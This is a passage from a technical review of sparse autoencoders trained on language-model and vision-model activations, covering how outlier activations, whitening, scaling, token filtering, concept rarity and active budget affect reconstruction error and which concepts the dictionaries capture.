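Llama-3.1-8B lost more. The share explained fell from 0.95 to 0.74 for the token's position and from 0.55 to 0.19 for how surprising the next token was. Both drops probably occurred because PC1 in Llama mainly separates the first token from the rest, and the word after a start-of-text token is unusually hard to predict. Token frequency was predicted almost as well as before. None of the five quantities is a concept an auditor would look for, so these results are only weak reassurance.

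### Why rotation does nothing for an SAE

Rotation helps quantization because rounding depends on the largest single coordinate. An SAE uses only inner products and lengths, and a rotation preserves both. Let $R$ be a rotation matrix, so that $(Ra)\cdot(Rb) = a \cdot b$ for any two vectors. Take any SAE for the original activations and rotate its encoder rows, decoder directions and bias, leaving the offsets $c_i$ alone. On a rotated activation $Rx$, the new SAE computes the score

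$$(Rw_i)\cdot(Rx - Rb) + c_i = w_i\cdot(x - b) + c_i$$

The scores are the same, so the sparsity rule keeps the same features at the same strengths. The reconstruction is

$$Rb + \sum_i z_i\,Ru_i = R\hat{x}, \qquad \|Rx - R\hat{x}\|^2 = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2$$

Every SAE for the original activations therefore has a matching SAE for the rotated ones, with the same features and error. For example, the activation vector $(10, 0)$ and the encoder row $(0.6, 0.8)$ give a score of 6. Rotating both by 45° gives $(7.07, 7.07)$ and $(-0.14, 0.99)$. The activation vector's largest coordinate shrinks by almost a third, but the score is still 6.

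Rotating the activations can change training slightly. If the starting directions are equally likely to point anywhere, rotation doesn't change their distribution, and plain gradient descent would follow the same path, only rotated. Adam rescales each coordinate's update separately, so training with and without rotation could give different results. But rotation changes neither the PC1 share nor the outlier severity $\gamma$, so it cannot remove the causes proposed in the first two views.

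### Whitening

Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, the closest SAE counterpart to SmoothQuant, shrinks massive activations. If a coordinate equals 2,622 on one token in 128 and is close to zero elsewhere, its standard deviation is about 231, and the large value drops to about 11. But the dominant direction may combine many coordinates, none of which is extreme, and rescaling them individually may not remove it. In the genomic model Evo1, adding this rescaling to centring reduced the share of features dead at the start of training from 73% to 49%.

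Whitening rescales the principal directions instead. It computes the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix of the activations, and splits the covariance into its principal directions $E$ and their variances $\lambda_i$. It then replaces each activation with

$$y = D^{-1/2}E^{\top}(x - \mu), \qquad D = \mathrm{diag}(\lambda_i + \varepsilon)$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. If we ignore $\varepsilon$, every direction of $y$ has variance 1. After the SAE reconstructs $y$, the inverse map returns the reconstruction to the original scale.

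Whitening changes which features TopK selects. Suppose one direction has a standard deviation of 100 and another has 1, and each has one matching feature. On some token, the activation lies half a standard deviation along the wide direction, a distance of 50, and four standard deviations along the narrow one, a distance of 4. Without whitening, TopK ranks the wide direction's feature far higher, although half a standard deviation is unremarkable. After whitening, the distances become 0.5 and 4, so the narrow direction's feature ranks higher. This would help a faint concept if it had a direction of its own.

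Whitening also amplifies noise. If a third direction has a standard deviation of 0.01 and contains only rounding error, a fluctuation of 0.04 along it also scores 4. In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2026) acknowledge that their SAEs may use capacity on noisy directions, and suggest combining whitening with denoising. They trained SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B with and without whitening. Whitening reduced the variance explained from 81.3% to 77.2% with ReLU and from 83.7% to 79.4% with TopK, a relative loss of about 5% in each case, but it improved most of their interpretability scores.

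They converted each reconstruction back to the original scale before computing the error, so the training loss still gave the most weight to high-variance directions. Simon and colleagues point out that measuring the error on the whitened vector also changes the objective. A direction with a thousandth of the variance of another then counts just as much, even though the high-variance directions may contain more of the structure worth finding.

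The constant $\varepsilon$ limits how much whitening equalizes variance across directions. Delisle and Tan set it to one ten-thousandth of PC1's variance. In Qwen-2.5-7B, all other directions together hold about 0.11% as much variance as PC1, so most of them individually fall far below $\varepsilon$. Their variances stay in nearly the same proportion to one another, and PC1 still holds at least 8% of the total after whitening. This whitening mostly shrinks PC1 and does little to amplify the faintest directions, whether they contain noise or concepts.

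Whitening worked about as well as PC1 removal in that model. With 64 numbers per token, it lowered the content error by 39.4%, compared with 37.6% for PC1 removal. It made the total error 2.4 times as large, because the SAE reconstructed PC1 less accurately. But the language model's loss with the reconstruction inserted was almost the same under both methods. In GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B, whitening changed the content error by less than 2% in relative terms.

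### Scaling each token

Scaling every activation vector to the same length stops one token with a very long vector from dominating the variance. In a 128-token passage, the first token then accounts for 1/128 of the total squared length, however long its original vector was. BatchTopK also no longer favours tokens because their original vectors were long.

Gao and colleagues subtracted the average of each vector's own coordinates and scaled the result to length 1, both before encoding and before computing errors. *ScopeSAE* (2026) trains one TopK dictionary on several layers at once and uses nearly the same step because its inputs differ so much in scale.

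Mean-centring removes a constant offset because it subtracts each coordinate's average over tokens. It is easily confused with subtracting the average of a vector's coordinates, which leaves most of a large offset in place. If one of 768 coordinates equals 100 on every token and the others average zero, subtracting the coordinate average reduces it only to about 99.9. Scaling doesn't remove a constant offset either. In the protein model ESM3, Simon and colleagues found that normalizing each token cut dead features from about 75% to 20%, but the dictionary matched fewer biological concepts than one trained without preprocessing.

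Scaling did not improve reconstruction in the language models that Delisle and Tan tested, either. Subtracting the coordinate average and scaling left GPT-2's content error at about 14% and raised Qwen-2.5-7B's from 32% to 47%. Part of that rise comes from measuring errors at the original scale, where tokens with long activation vectors count for more, after training that gave those tokens no extra weight. But the language model's loss also rose, from 2.50 to 2.66, so the dictionary really was worse for the model.

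Scale also affects how trustworthy the published score is. For one of OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, the content error was 1.03 times the total error on normalized vectors but 10.9 times on the original ones. The lower figure is more relevant if the next layer normalizes its input. But someone who inserts the reconstruction at its original scale and reports variance explained there would still get a misleadingly high score.

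### Leaving tokens out

The simplest remedy is to drop the tokens that carry the extreme values. In Llama-3.1-8B, dropping the first position nearly eliminates the dominant direction, but only because the tokenizer puts a start-of-text token there. When Delisle and Tan ran the model without that token, the PC1 share was 98.2%, and dropping the first position lowered it only to 91.3%, apparently because extreme values then appeared on other tokens too.

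In Gemma-2-2B, by contrast, leaving out the first position lowered PC1's share only from 76.5% to 66.7%, but leaving out all of the tokenizer's special tokens lowered it to 14.9%. When the input had no start-of-text token, the share was only 8.8% before anything was left out. In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1's share was still 99.7% after leaving out the first position and any special tokens.

You can filter tokens by length without knowing where the extreme ones are. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs without any token whose distance from the mean was more than ten times the median. The table shows the content error on the tokens that passed the filter, and the language model's loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the activations of every token.

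| Model | Content error on ordinary tokens: standard | Filtered | Loss on all tokens: standard | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 13.6% | 13.4% | 4.11 | 5.32 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 22.9% | 22.8% | 3.20 | 3.50 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 19.8% | 19.5% | 3.04 | 3.77 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 27.8% | 34.3% | 2.50 | 2.87 |

The loss rose because these SAEs fail on tokens they never saw in training. Anyone who uses such an SAE has to apply the same filter again and pass the long vectors through unchanged. On ordinary tokens, filtering barely helped in three of the models and made the SAE clearly worse in Qwen, the model that most needed a remedy. It isn't clear why, but removing PC1 reduced Qwen's error on the same tokens to 23.6%.

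### What the public dictionaries do

Developers have combined these steps in different ways. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a set of SAEs for Gemma 2, divides all activations at each layer by one constant and skips the start, end and padding tokens. The constant makes training settings easier to reuse between layers, but it scales every token equally. It therefore doesn't change the PC1 share or any ranking, so any protection comes from skipping those tokens. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), by the Qwen Team, covers every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. The team used the auxiliary loss and removed activations with extremely large norms, which they found most often on the first token in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. Almost all of the released SAEs had a negligible number of dead features.

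Delisle and Tan measured 44 checkpoints from four collections, and a further six from Qwen-Scope.

| Dictionaries | Reported preprocessing | Content error divided by total error |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-2 | Subtracts the coordinate average, scales each vector to length 1 | 1.03 |
| *Gemma Scope*, Gemma 2 | One constant; skips start, end and padding tokens | 1.04–1.56 |
| Gemma Scope 2, Gemma-3-1B | Skips start, end and padding tokens | 1.35–2.20 |
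| Llama Scope, Llama-3.1-8B | Skips start, end and padding tokens | 1.02–1.06 |
| *Qwen-Scope*, Qwen3-8B | Removes extreme-norm activations | 4–220 on all tokens; mostly about 1.03 after filtering |

Each ratio is close to $1/(1 - w_1)$, so it gives a rough estimate of the share of variance that PC1 still holds. A ratio of 1.05 means about 5%, while 2.1, the median for Gemma Scope 2, means about 52%. Skipping special tokens was therefore enough for Llama but not for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, the only one from the Gemma Scope 2 collection that Delisle and Tan tested.

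The ratio for Gemma 2 varied between layers, which the median doesn't show. It was about 1.05 in the early and late layers, but 1.25 in the middle layer of the 2-billion-parameter model and 1.56 in the middle layer of the 9-billion-parameter model. In one of the sparser dictionaries for the 9-billion model's middle layer, a total error of 25% corresponded to a content error of 39%. This distortion is real but much smaller than a factor of 892.

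The Qwen result depends on also applying the filter when the dictionary is used. When a released dictionary for layer 7 of Qwen3-8B was applied to every token, its content error was 178 times the content variance. Always returning the average would give an error equal to the variance. Excluding the longest 0.8% of vectors reduced the error to 25% of the variance. The Qwen Team didn't publish their cutoff, but the choice hardly matters at layers 7 and 18, where cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length removed the same share of tokens and gave the same errors. At layer 30, a cutoff of 20 times the median removed no tokens and left the PC1 share at 75%, while the two lower cutoffs reduced it to 8%.

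A ratio near 1 means that the reported error closely matches the error on the content variance, but both can still be large. The Llama Scope dictionaries left 32–42% of the total variance unexplained, and almost exactly the same share of the content variance.

### Late layers and register tokens

Some activations need no treatment. At the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 accounts for only 11% of the variance, removing it slightly lowered the share of the top 50 features that recurred, from 96% to 92%. Where PC1 accounts for over 90% of the variance, removing it raised that share from 14% to 68% at layer 3 and from 8% to 92% at layer 12. Gao and colleagues took GPT-4's activations five-sixths of the way through the network, where the extreme values may already have faded if GPT-4 resembles Pythia. Many other studies use middle layers, where PC1's share of the variance is usually near its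 peak.

Vision models provide the closest test of a model built without outliers. DINOv2, which divides an image into patches and treats each as a token, develops very long vectors on a few background patches. Some versions have registers, which are extra blank tokens that the model can use for internal computation instead of those patches. Delisle and Tan trained BatchTopK SAEs on patch activations from versions with and without registers.

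| DINOv2-base | PC1 share | Longest vector relative to median | Total error | Content error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No registers | 96.2% | 57 | 1.3% | 34.3% |
| Trained with four registers | 4.0% | 1.7 | 42.8% | 44.1% |
| One register added afterwards, 50 neurons redirected | 4.0% | 2.3 | 41.5% | 42.9% |

The third version requires no retraining. It finds the neurons that produce the long vectors and redirects their output to an added token. Redirecting only two neurons left a PC1 share of 76%.

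Registers almost eliminate the gap between the total error and the content error, as the third view predicts. The gap shrank because the outliers no longer hid the error, so the total error rose from 1.3% to over 40%. The content error also rose. The models' content may differ, so the two content errors aren't strictly comparable, but removing the outliers clearly didn't produce a dictionary that captures most of what is left.

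For language models, a start-of-text token can play a similar role, as it does in Llama. Changes to pretraining could do more, but Simon and colleagues note that the published proposals target spikes on individual tokens. A model trained that way could still have constant offsets, and its SAE would still need centring.

### Where the standard recipe falls short

Centring is the remedy with the strongest record. Simon and colleagues measured dead features at the start of training in every layer of their models. In each language model, even the layer where centring worked least well had no dead features afterwards, down from 33% in GPT-2 and 68% in ModernBERT.

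Centring fails when most of the variance lies in very few directions. Evo1 still had 58% dead features after centring and a full training run. Early layers of four other models, three for proteins and one for images, started with 21–26% dead features after centring, though training can revive features more easily at that level. Simon and colleagues predict these failures from the effective rank, a rough count of the directions that matter, calculated as the exponential of the entropy of the variance shares. They recommend whitening when the effective rank is below about 2% of the number of coordinates. Whitening left no dead features at the start of training in any model. In the language models, the effective rank was 20–46% of the number of coordinates.

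That doesn't contradict the PC1 shares of over 90% in language models. Simon and colleagues rescale every token before computing the effective rank, so a few long vectors barely affect it. The effective rank shows whether typical tokens vary in many directions, but it can't rule out a dominant PC1 in the raw activations.

Language model activations can also be low-rank. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) found that attention outputs in language models occupy far fewer directions than they could, and traced this to the matrix that combines the heads. An SAE trained on those outputs rather than on the residual stream may therefore have many dead features after centring. Starting the features within the high-variance directions helps in such cases, but in Evo1 it worked only when all of them started in one or two directions, which defeats the purpose of a large dictionary.

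The cosine-scoring experiments are harder to reconcile with the third view. Naihin and Stambler initialised their ordinary SAE's bias to the geometric median and trained it with the auxiliary loss, and it had no dead features. Single features in this SAE still predicted labelled concepts with only 66.7% accuracy, compared with 81.3% for the cosine-scored version. Centring and reviving dead features therefore don't fix everything that the first view describes.

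However, the ordinary SAE had no per-token scaling, which is also a standard step. One of their variants adds it by scaling each centred vector and each encoder row to length 1, then restoring the original vector's length after decoding. In a single run, this variant reached 78.3%, about four-fifths of the improvement. Implementation matters, because at a later layer, scaling the inputs without also scaling the encoder rows or restoring the length left 93.5% of features dead. These results suggest that careful per-token scaling fixes most of the problem that the usual recipe leaves. This supports a version of the third view, but many public dictionaries don't do all the scaling it requires.

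### Whether filtering discards content

Dropping a start-of-text token loses no information about the text, because in a left-to-right model that token can attend only to itself.

Extreme tokens after the first position, such as full stops and line breaks, can carry information about earlier words because they can attend to them. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the dominant direction doesn't depend on the first position. Sun, Canziani and colleagues give some reason to think that little is lost even at these later tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, tokens with massive activations become almost identical once the large values appear, with cosine similarities close to 1, so little of their content reaches the next module after normalization.

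But the content may still be present alongside the large values. Layers only add to the residual stream, and once a later layer cancels the extreme values, normalization no longer suppresses the rest. A model could store something at a full stop in an early layer and read it in a late one. A filter that removes unusually long activation vectors would then drop that token in the middle layers, where many SAEs are trained, but keep it in the late ones. The reconstruction tests can't show whether this happens, because they measure how much variance an SAE captures, not what that variance represents.

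Fewer than 3% of tokens had high norms in the models where Delisle and Tan counted them, so an auditor could feasibly examine those tokens separately. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) takes this approach with DINOv2, training one SAE on the high-norm patches, another on the registers and a third on ordinary patches. Each dictionary then covers only one kind of token, so high-norm tokens no longer share a limited set of features with the others.

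## View four: rare and faint concepts are missed with or without outliers

An SAE can miss a rare or faint concept because leaving it out barely raises the average squared error. On this view, most misses would remain even if the language model had no extreme activations.

### What a dictionary slot is worth

Suppose a concept has its own direction, at right angles to everything else the SAE reconstructs. It appears on a fraction $p$ of tokens, with strength $s$ along that direction. Without a feature for it, the SAE makes a squared error of $s^2$ on each of those tokens and none on the others. A feature that matches the direction removes this error, so it lowers the average loss by

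$$V = p\;\mathbb{E}[s^2 \mid \text{concept present}]$$

A concept with a strength of 2 on one token in 10,000 is worth 0.0004. One with a strength of 10 on one token in 100 is worth 1, or 2,500 times as much. Frequency accounts for a factor of 100 and strength, which is squared, for a factor of 25. A concept half as strong as another therefore has to be four times as common to be worth the same. No other direction appears in the formula, so the first concept would be worth just as little without outliers.

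A penalty of $\lambda$ per active feature, as in JumpReLU, lowers the value of the slot to $p\,(\mathbb{E}[s^2] - \lambda)$, so a concept so faint that $\mathbb{E}[s^2] < \lambda$ isn't worth learning, however common it is. TopK has no penalty, but a feature that enters the top $k$ pushes another one out, which reduces the benefit of each activation by roughly the squared contribution of the displaced feature.

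Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, used the same accounting to work out which concepts a dictionary learns as it grows. If all concepts are equally strong, a dictionary with $n$ slots does best by using one for each of the $n$ most frequent concepts. In their simulation, the frequency of the $i$-th most common concept was proportional to $i^{-1.5}$, so a dictionary four times as large reaches concepts that are eight times as rare.

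Even large dictionaries lack features for some of what a model knows. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites an example from a dictionary of 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list every London borough, but the dictionary had features for only about 60% of them.

Common concepts can also take more than one slot each. Some concepts vary along several dimensions, like a position on a circle, and an SAE can keep lowering its error by covering the circle with more features, each for a shorter arc. In a simulation by Michaud and colleagues, one very common concept of this kind took up so many slots that a dictionary of 100 million features learned only 3 million concepts. They leave open whether real models behave like this. When the points in their tests also varied in distance from the centre, extra features soon stopped helping the SAEs.

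### Misses in data without outliers

Researchers can test this directly with artificial activations, because they choose the true directions and can leave outliers out. In the experiment by Korznikov and colleagues where TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, all directions had similar strengths, but their frequencies ranged from one sample in 16 to one in about 316,000. When every direction had the same frequency, TopK recovered 99.9%. The average number of active directions was the same in both versions, so the unequal frequencies caused the loss. With unequal frequencies, the directions TopK found were almost all among the most frequent.

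Rarity doesn't explain why the other three designs did so badly in that experiment, because they also failed when the directions were equally frequent. In that case, BatchTopK matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions.

The missing directions are so rare that recovering them all would barely have lowered the training loss. If TopK found exactly the most frequent 43% of directions, the other 57% would together account for only about 1.4% of the total variance. TopK left 29% of the variance unexplained, so most of its error must have come from something other than missing directions, such as wrong strengths or wrong choices among overlapping directions.

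Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger artificial test with 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions. The concepts' average strengths ranged from 4 to 5, and vector lengths averaged 28 with a standard deviation of 5, so there were no extreme tokens. They recommend training dictionaries of 4,096 features on this data, because real dictionaries are also smaller than the number of concepts in a model. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same data and treats the 4,096 most frequent concepts as roughly the ones such a dictionary learns.

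The SAEs were imperfect even on the concepts they did learn. Features in the best SAE detected their best-matching concepts with an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent concepts, so the activations contained enough information to detect these concepts almost perfectly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute part of the shortfall to the small dictionary, since blending several concepts into one feature lowers squared error when there isn't room for all of them.

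Faintness alone also makes concepts hard to detect in this data. About 34 concepts are active at once, each with a strength of about 4.5, and two directions in 768 dimensions typically overlap with a cosine of about 0.036. If an encoder row points along its concept's direction, the other active concepts add random noise of about $4.5 \times 0.036 \times \sqrt{33}$, or 0.9, to its score. A concept with a strength of 1 hardly stands out from that noise, while one with a strength of 5 is easy to detect. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made strengths vary more, F1 fell for every type of SAE because weak occurrences were hard to distinguish from this overlap.

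### Training on a narrower subject

If rarity is the problem, making a concept more common in the SAE's training text should help. This raises $p$ but leaves the language model and most of its outliers unchanged.

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) made an early attempt at this in *Decoding Dark Matter*. They used a sample of 9,200 tokens from physics papers to find 13.9 million related tokens in a general web corpus, then trained a general SAE for Gemma-2b, with 16,384 features, further on those related tokens. Its features covered a larger share of the rare physics terms than those of an SAE trained further on the whole corpus.

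They also tested whether such dictionaries are more useful. A classifier built on Pythia-70M had learned to identify professions from biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it relied on gender. The researchers deleted the SAE features that carried gender information and measured accuracy on the group where the classifier did worst.

| Dictionary | Worst-group accuracy, general SAE | Specialised SAE |
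|---|---|---|
| Full size | 76.0% | 88.5% |
| Full size, classifier retrained afterwards | 89.0% | 89.5% |
| One-eighth size | 48.6% | 78.8% |
| One-eighth size, classifier retrained afterwards | 57.1% | 88.5% |

At full size, the specialised SAE had 908 active features and the general one had 602. The specialised SAE helped most when slots were scarce, as the formula predicts. But gender is not a rare concept, so this test shows the value of a better-fitting dictionary more than the recovery of rare concepts. Retraining the classifier also removed nearly all the specialised SAE's advantage at full size.

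Muhamed and colleagues changed the loss as well. They replaced the average error with a tilted one that gives more weight to badly reconstructed examples:

$$L_t = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\,t L_j}\right)$$

$L_j$ is the loss on example $j$ of $N$. The tilted loss is close to the ordinary average when $t$ is near 0 and close to the largest single loss when $t$ is very large. In a tiny model, a high $t$ lowered the error on rare tokens and slightly raised the average error. But in a model with massive activations, the largest errors may fall on the longest vectors, and the tilted loss would then emphasise outliers rather than rare concepts.

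O'Neill and colleagues trained JumpReLU SAEs from scratch on medical text alone, using layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models and about 195,000 examples (50 million tokens). At the same sparsity, these SAEs explained 15–20% more of the variance than *Gemma Scope* dictionaries trained on general text. The medical SAEs had features for infectious mononucleosis and loss of taste, while the *Gemma Scope* features the researchers list for medical text included ones for the word "often" and the articles "a" and "an".

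Both sets of SAEs use activations from the same layers of the same models, so the improvement is hard to attribute to outliers. Some of the improvement may come from the format of the text rather than its subject. About 183,000 of the examples came from one collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and an SAE trained on that format should reconstruct it well.

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to safety. They wanted to interpret a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers during training. Because safety data was scarce, they trained an SAE first on 100 million tokens of general text and then on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They identified 32 safety-related features in a dictionary of 16,384, but this count doesn't show how many an SAE trained only on general text would have found.

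### A larger active budget can hide weak features

In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) treat safety as a subject that rarely comes up in ordinary text. They trained SAEs on queries and answers about politics, pornography, violence and terror to learn which settings give the most features for these subjects. To find these features, they had a language model rewrite 10,000 queries to remove the sensitive concept and keep the rest similar, then looked for features that fired mainly on the original versions.

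The table shows the results for MLP outputs at layer 17 of Qwen2.5-3B, with a dictionary of 20,480 features.

| Active budget $k$ | Reconstruction error | Live features | Safety-related features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 89% | 366 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 98% | 1,160 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 92% | 775 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 95% | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 94% | 0 |

From $k = 200$ upward, reconstruction kept improving while the safety-related features disappeared. A likely reason is that each activation vector has only 2,048 coordinates. With 2,000 active features, an SAE can rebuild almost any vector from arbitrary directions, so training doesn't require its features to match concepts. Dead features can't explain the loss, because at least 92% of the dictionary was alive at each of those settings. Neither can rarity in the training text, which was about these subjects throughout.

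Few people would train an SAE with $k = 2{,}000$, but $k$ can also matter within the usual range. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* measures the sensitivity of features, defined as how often a feature that is active on a text is still active on a paraphrase of it. The researchers trained TopK SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 with three dictionary sizes and three values of $k$, using three random starts for each combination.

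| Setting | Values | Sensitivity of rare features |
|---|---|---|
| Active budget $k$ | 32, 64, 128 | 64.5%, 59.1%, 49.7% |
| Dictionary size | 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 | 57.5%, 58.9%, 57.0% |

Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 lowered the sensitivity of rare features by 14.8 percentage points, while reconstruction error in the largest dictionary fell from 1.35 to 0.89. Dictionary size had little effect.

A small drop in score can remove a faint feature because scores are crowded near the cutoff. The few highest scores on a text are usually far apart, but lower scores are closer together. In these SAEs, the scores just above and just below the cutoff differed by less than 0.01 on 10% of texts at $k = 32$ and on 54% at $k = 128$. Suppose a feature at rank 120 scores 0.50 and the cutoff is 0.48. A paraphrase that lowers the score by 0.05 removes the feature, even though it keeps 90% of its score. A strong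 feature could lose the same amount and stay active.

Distance to the cutoff did predict which features dropped out. With $k = 128$, active features with an average rank of 41 dropped out on 20% of paraphrases, and those with an average rank of 104 dropped out on 90%. The same pattern appeared in a JumpReLU dictionary from *Gemma Scope*, where 62% of the activations closest to their feature's threshold dropped out, compared with 1.5% of those furthest from it.

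However, lower sensitivity doesn't necessarily mean that an auditor sees less, because the measure covers only features that were active on the original text. A feature at rank 100 is never active at $k = 32$, so it doesn't count toward the average there. At $k = 128$ it is active on the original text and on a few of the paraphrases. The larger budget therefore lowers the average by adding unreliable features, but some of them may carry evidence that would be absent at the smaller budget.

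The researchers also tried to fix the problem. Widening the gap between scores on either side of the cutoff quadrupled reconstruction error and lowered sensitivity further. A more targeted loss, which compares each text with a paraphrase, worked better. It penalises the SAE when a feature that was active on the text does not score above the features just below the paraphrase's cutoff. On texts not used to choose the settings, this raised the sensitivity of rare features by 8.83 points, from 46.7% to 55.5%, with almost no loss of accuracy. The gain was only 1.7 points in a Qwen model, and in Gemma-2-9B sensitivity fell by 0.8 points.

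Part of the gain on GPT-2 has little to do with meaning. In a related check, the new loss raised the share of rare features that stayed active on a paraphrase of the same text from 69.0% to 75.5%. But it also raised the share active on a paraphrase of a different text from 45.2% to 50.7%, so most of the improvement came from features becoming more active in general.

The study also defines "rare" generously, as firing on 0.5% to 5% of tokens. Its averages leave out anything rarer, which excluded about 8,800 of the 11,900 live features in the main dictionary. A concept that appears on one token in 10,000 would be far below this range.

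### What the remaining error consists of

If rare concepts are missing from a dictionary, they should leave traces in its reconstruction error. Suppose an SAE omits a concept that has its own direction. The error on each token then includes whatever the activation had along that direction, which is a linear function of the activation. This is why Engels and colleagues tried to predict the error vector from the activation with a linear map $B$:

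$$x - \hat{x} = \underbrace{Bx}_{\text{predictable}} + \underbrace{r}_{\text{unpredictable}}$$

The remainder $r$ depends on the activation in a more complicated way, as it would if the error came from choosing the wrong features or from structure that single directions can't capture.

For layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, with about 60 active features, they fitted a curve to the FVU of *Gemma Scope* dictionaries with $n$ features:

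$$\mathrm{FVU}(n) \approx 0.186 + 2.708\,n^{-0.317}$$

The unpredictable part was about 0.122 at every dictionary size. The curve levels off at 0.186, so a further 0.064 is predictable but would remain in a larger dictionary. Engels and colleagues interpret only the part that shrinks as the dictionary grows as missing features. Putting two dictionary sizes into the curve gives the following breakdown.

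| Share of the total variance | 16,000 features | 1 million features |
|---|---|---|
| Missing features | 12.5% | 3.3% |
| Predictable, but does not shrink | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Unpredictable | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| All unexplained variance | 31.1% | 21.9% |

On this reading, missing features make up 40% of the error in the smaller dictionary and 15% in the larger one. But even 3.3% of the variance could hold a very large number of rare concepts, as the artificial data shows.

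Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with a slower procedure that searches the same dictionary for a good combination of features on each token. This reduced the total error by 3–5% but left the unpredictable part almost unchanged. Larger SAEs also made their largest errors on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

The analysis left out the first token, so none of this error comes from it. The results from O'Neill and colleagues fit the idea that rare concepts make up part of the predictable error. Their medical SAEs had a smaller error on medical text than *Gemma Scope* did, and a linear map could predict less of that error.

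### How outliers and rarity interact

Someone who blames outliers can accept all of this and reply that the two causes work together. If a slot tracks the length of a token's vector, a rare concept cannot use it. The lowest-ranked concepts lose their slots first, so crowding by long vectors would mostly harm the concepts that are already marginal.

The reply is right in principle, and the frequency curve from Michaud and colleagues suggests roughly how large the effect is. If outliers take up a fraction $f$ of the slots and all concepts are equally strong, a concept must be $(1 - f)^{-1.5}$ times as frequent to get a slot as it would without outliers.

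| Slots lost | Basis for the figure | Required frequency rises by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Features partly aligned with PC1, in the dictionaries of Delisle and Tan | 1.015 |
| 70% | Dead features, roughly as in AlphaFold3 | 6 |
| 87% | All unmatched features in the ordinary SAE of Naihin and Stambler | 20 |

The last row is an upper limit, because many of those unmatched features probably carry content. The middle row describes SAEs that researchers can repair by centring, and SAEs trained on language models seldom lose so many features this way. For a well-trained SAE on a language model, the effect could therefore range from negligible to large, depending on how many of its live features only track length.

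Outliers could also reduce the influence of rare concepts on training, since long vectors produce larger gradients. Naihin and Stambler found that correcting for this made little difference, though they measured success on eight standard datasets of labelled concepts, which weren't designed to test rarity. But outliers cannot change the order of the remaining concepts, because in the formula for $V$, removing one large direction doesn't change the value of any other direction. The freed slots go to the next most valuable concepts, and a concept with a value of 0.0004 may still be far down the list.

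The artificial data separates the effects of frequency and outliers most cleanly. It shows that unequal frequency is enough to make an SAE miss most directions, but not how much worse an outlier would make the problem. Training an SAE on a narrower subject changes the frequencies in a real model and leaves its outliers mostly unchanged, but it also changes the format and variety of the text. The active-budget experiments varied $k$ and dictionary size but not the outliers, so they can't show whether weak features would be further from the cutoff without outliers.

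Experiments that remove the outliers didn't look for rare concepts. Removing PC1 lowered the content error by less than 5% in every model except Qwen-2.5-7B, so most of the unexplained variance has some other source. But a rare concept contributes so little variance that it could reappear in the dictionary without noticeably changing that figure. Tripling the dictionary size of an ordinary SAE left even more of its features dead, so a small dictionary can't be the whole reason for its poor results. That test didn't look for rare concepts either.

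A decisive experiment would plant concepts of known frequency and strength in activations, then count how many the SAE recovers with and without an outlier direction. If the outlier mainly takes up slots, removing it should let the SAE recover the concepts just below the old limit, but not the rarest ones. If the outlier also distorts the scores, removing it should let the SAE recover faint concepts across the whole range of frequencies.

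## Do repaired dictionaries find concepts that ordinary ones miss?

If extreme values change what an SAE learns, a repaired dictionary, trained without their influence, should have features for more concepts than an ordinary one. If they only distort scores and rankings, the two should cover about the same concepts. Researchers have compared the two for four repairs: cosine scoring, whitening, mean-centring and PC1 removal.

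Most of them used sparse probing. The researcher takes passages labelled, for example, as French or not French, and finds the feature whose activations best separate the two groups. A simple classifier then uses that feature alone to label new passages. High accuracy suggests that the dictionary has a feature close to the labelled concept.

| Repair | Tested on | Measure | Ordinary | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
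| Cosine scoring | Qwen3-8B | Accuracy with one feature | 66.7% | 81.3% |
| Whitening, ReLU | Pythia-160M, Gemma-2-2B | Accuracy with one feature | 75.7% | 81.2% |
| Whitening, TopK | Pythia-160M, Gemma-2-2B | Accuracy with one feature | 75.4% | 80.9% |
| Mean-centring | ESM3, a protein model | Known concepts matched, of 187 | 61 | 100 |
| PC1 removal | Eight language models | Accuracy with one feature, averaged over models | 58.6% | 58.4% |

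The accuracies aren't comparable between repairs, because the tasks differ.

### Where cosine scoring helps

The gain of 14.6 percentage points that Naihin and Stambler report is an average over eight datasets and three training runs. The table below shows one of those runs by dataset, with three datasets on professions averaged into one row. The cosine-scored SAEs had a learned exponent on vector length, either one for the whole dictionary or one for each feature.

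| Task | Ordinary | Cosine, shared exponent | Cosine, exponent per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human language of a text | 64.4% | 98.6% | 99.2% |
| Programming language | 51.5% | 70.0% | 81.3% |
| Profession in a biography | 61.3% | 77.9% | 79.5% |
| Product category of a review | 71.2% | 71.3% | 71.5% |
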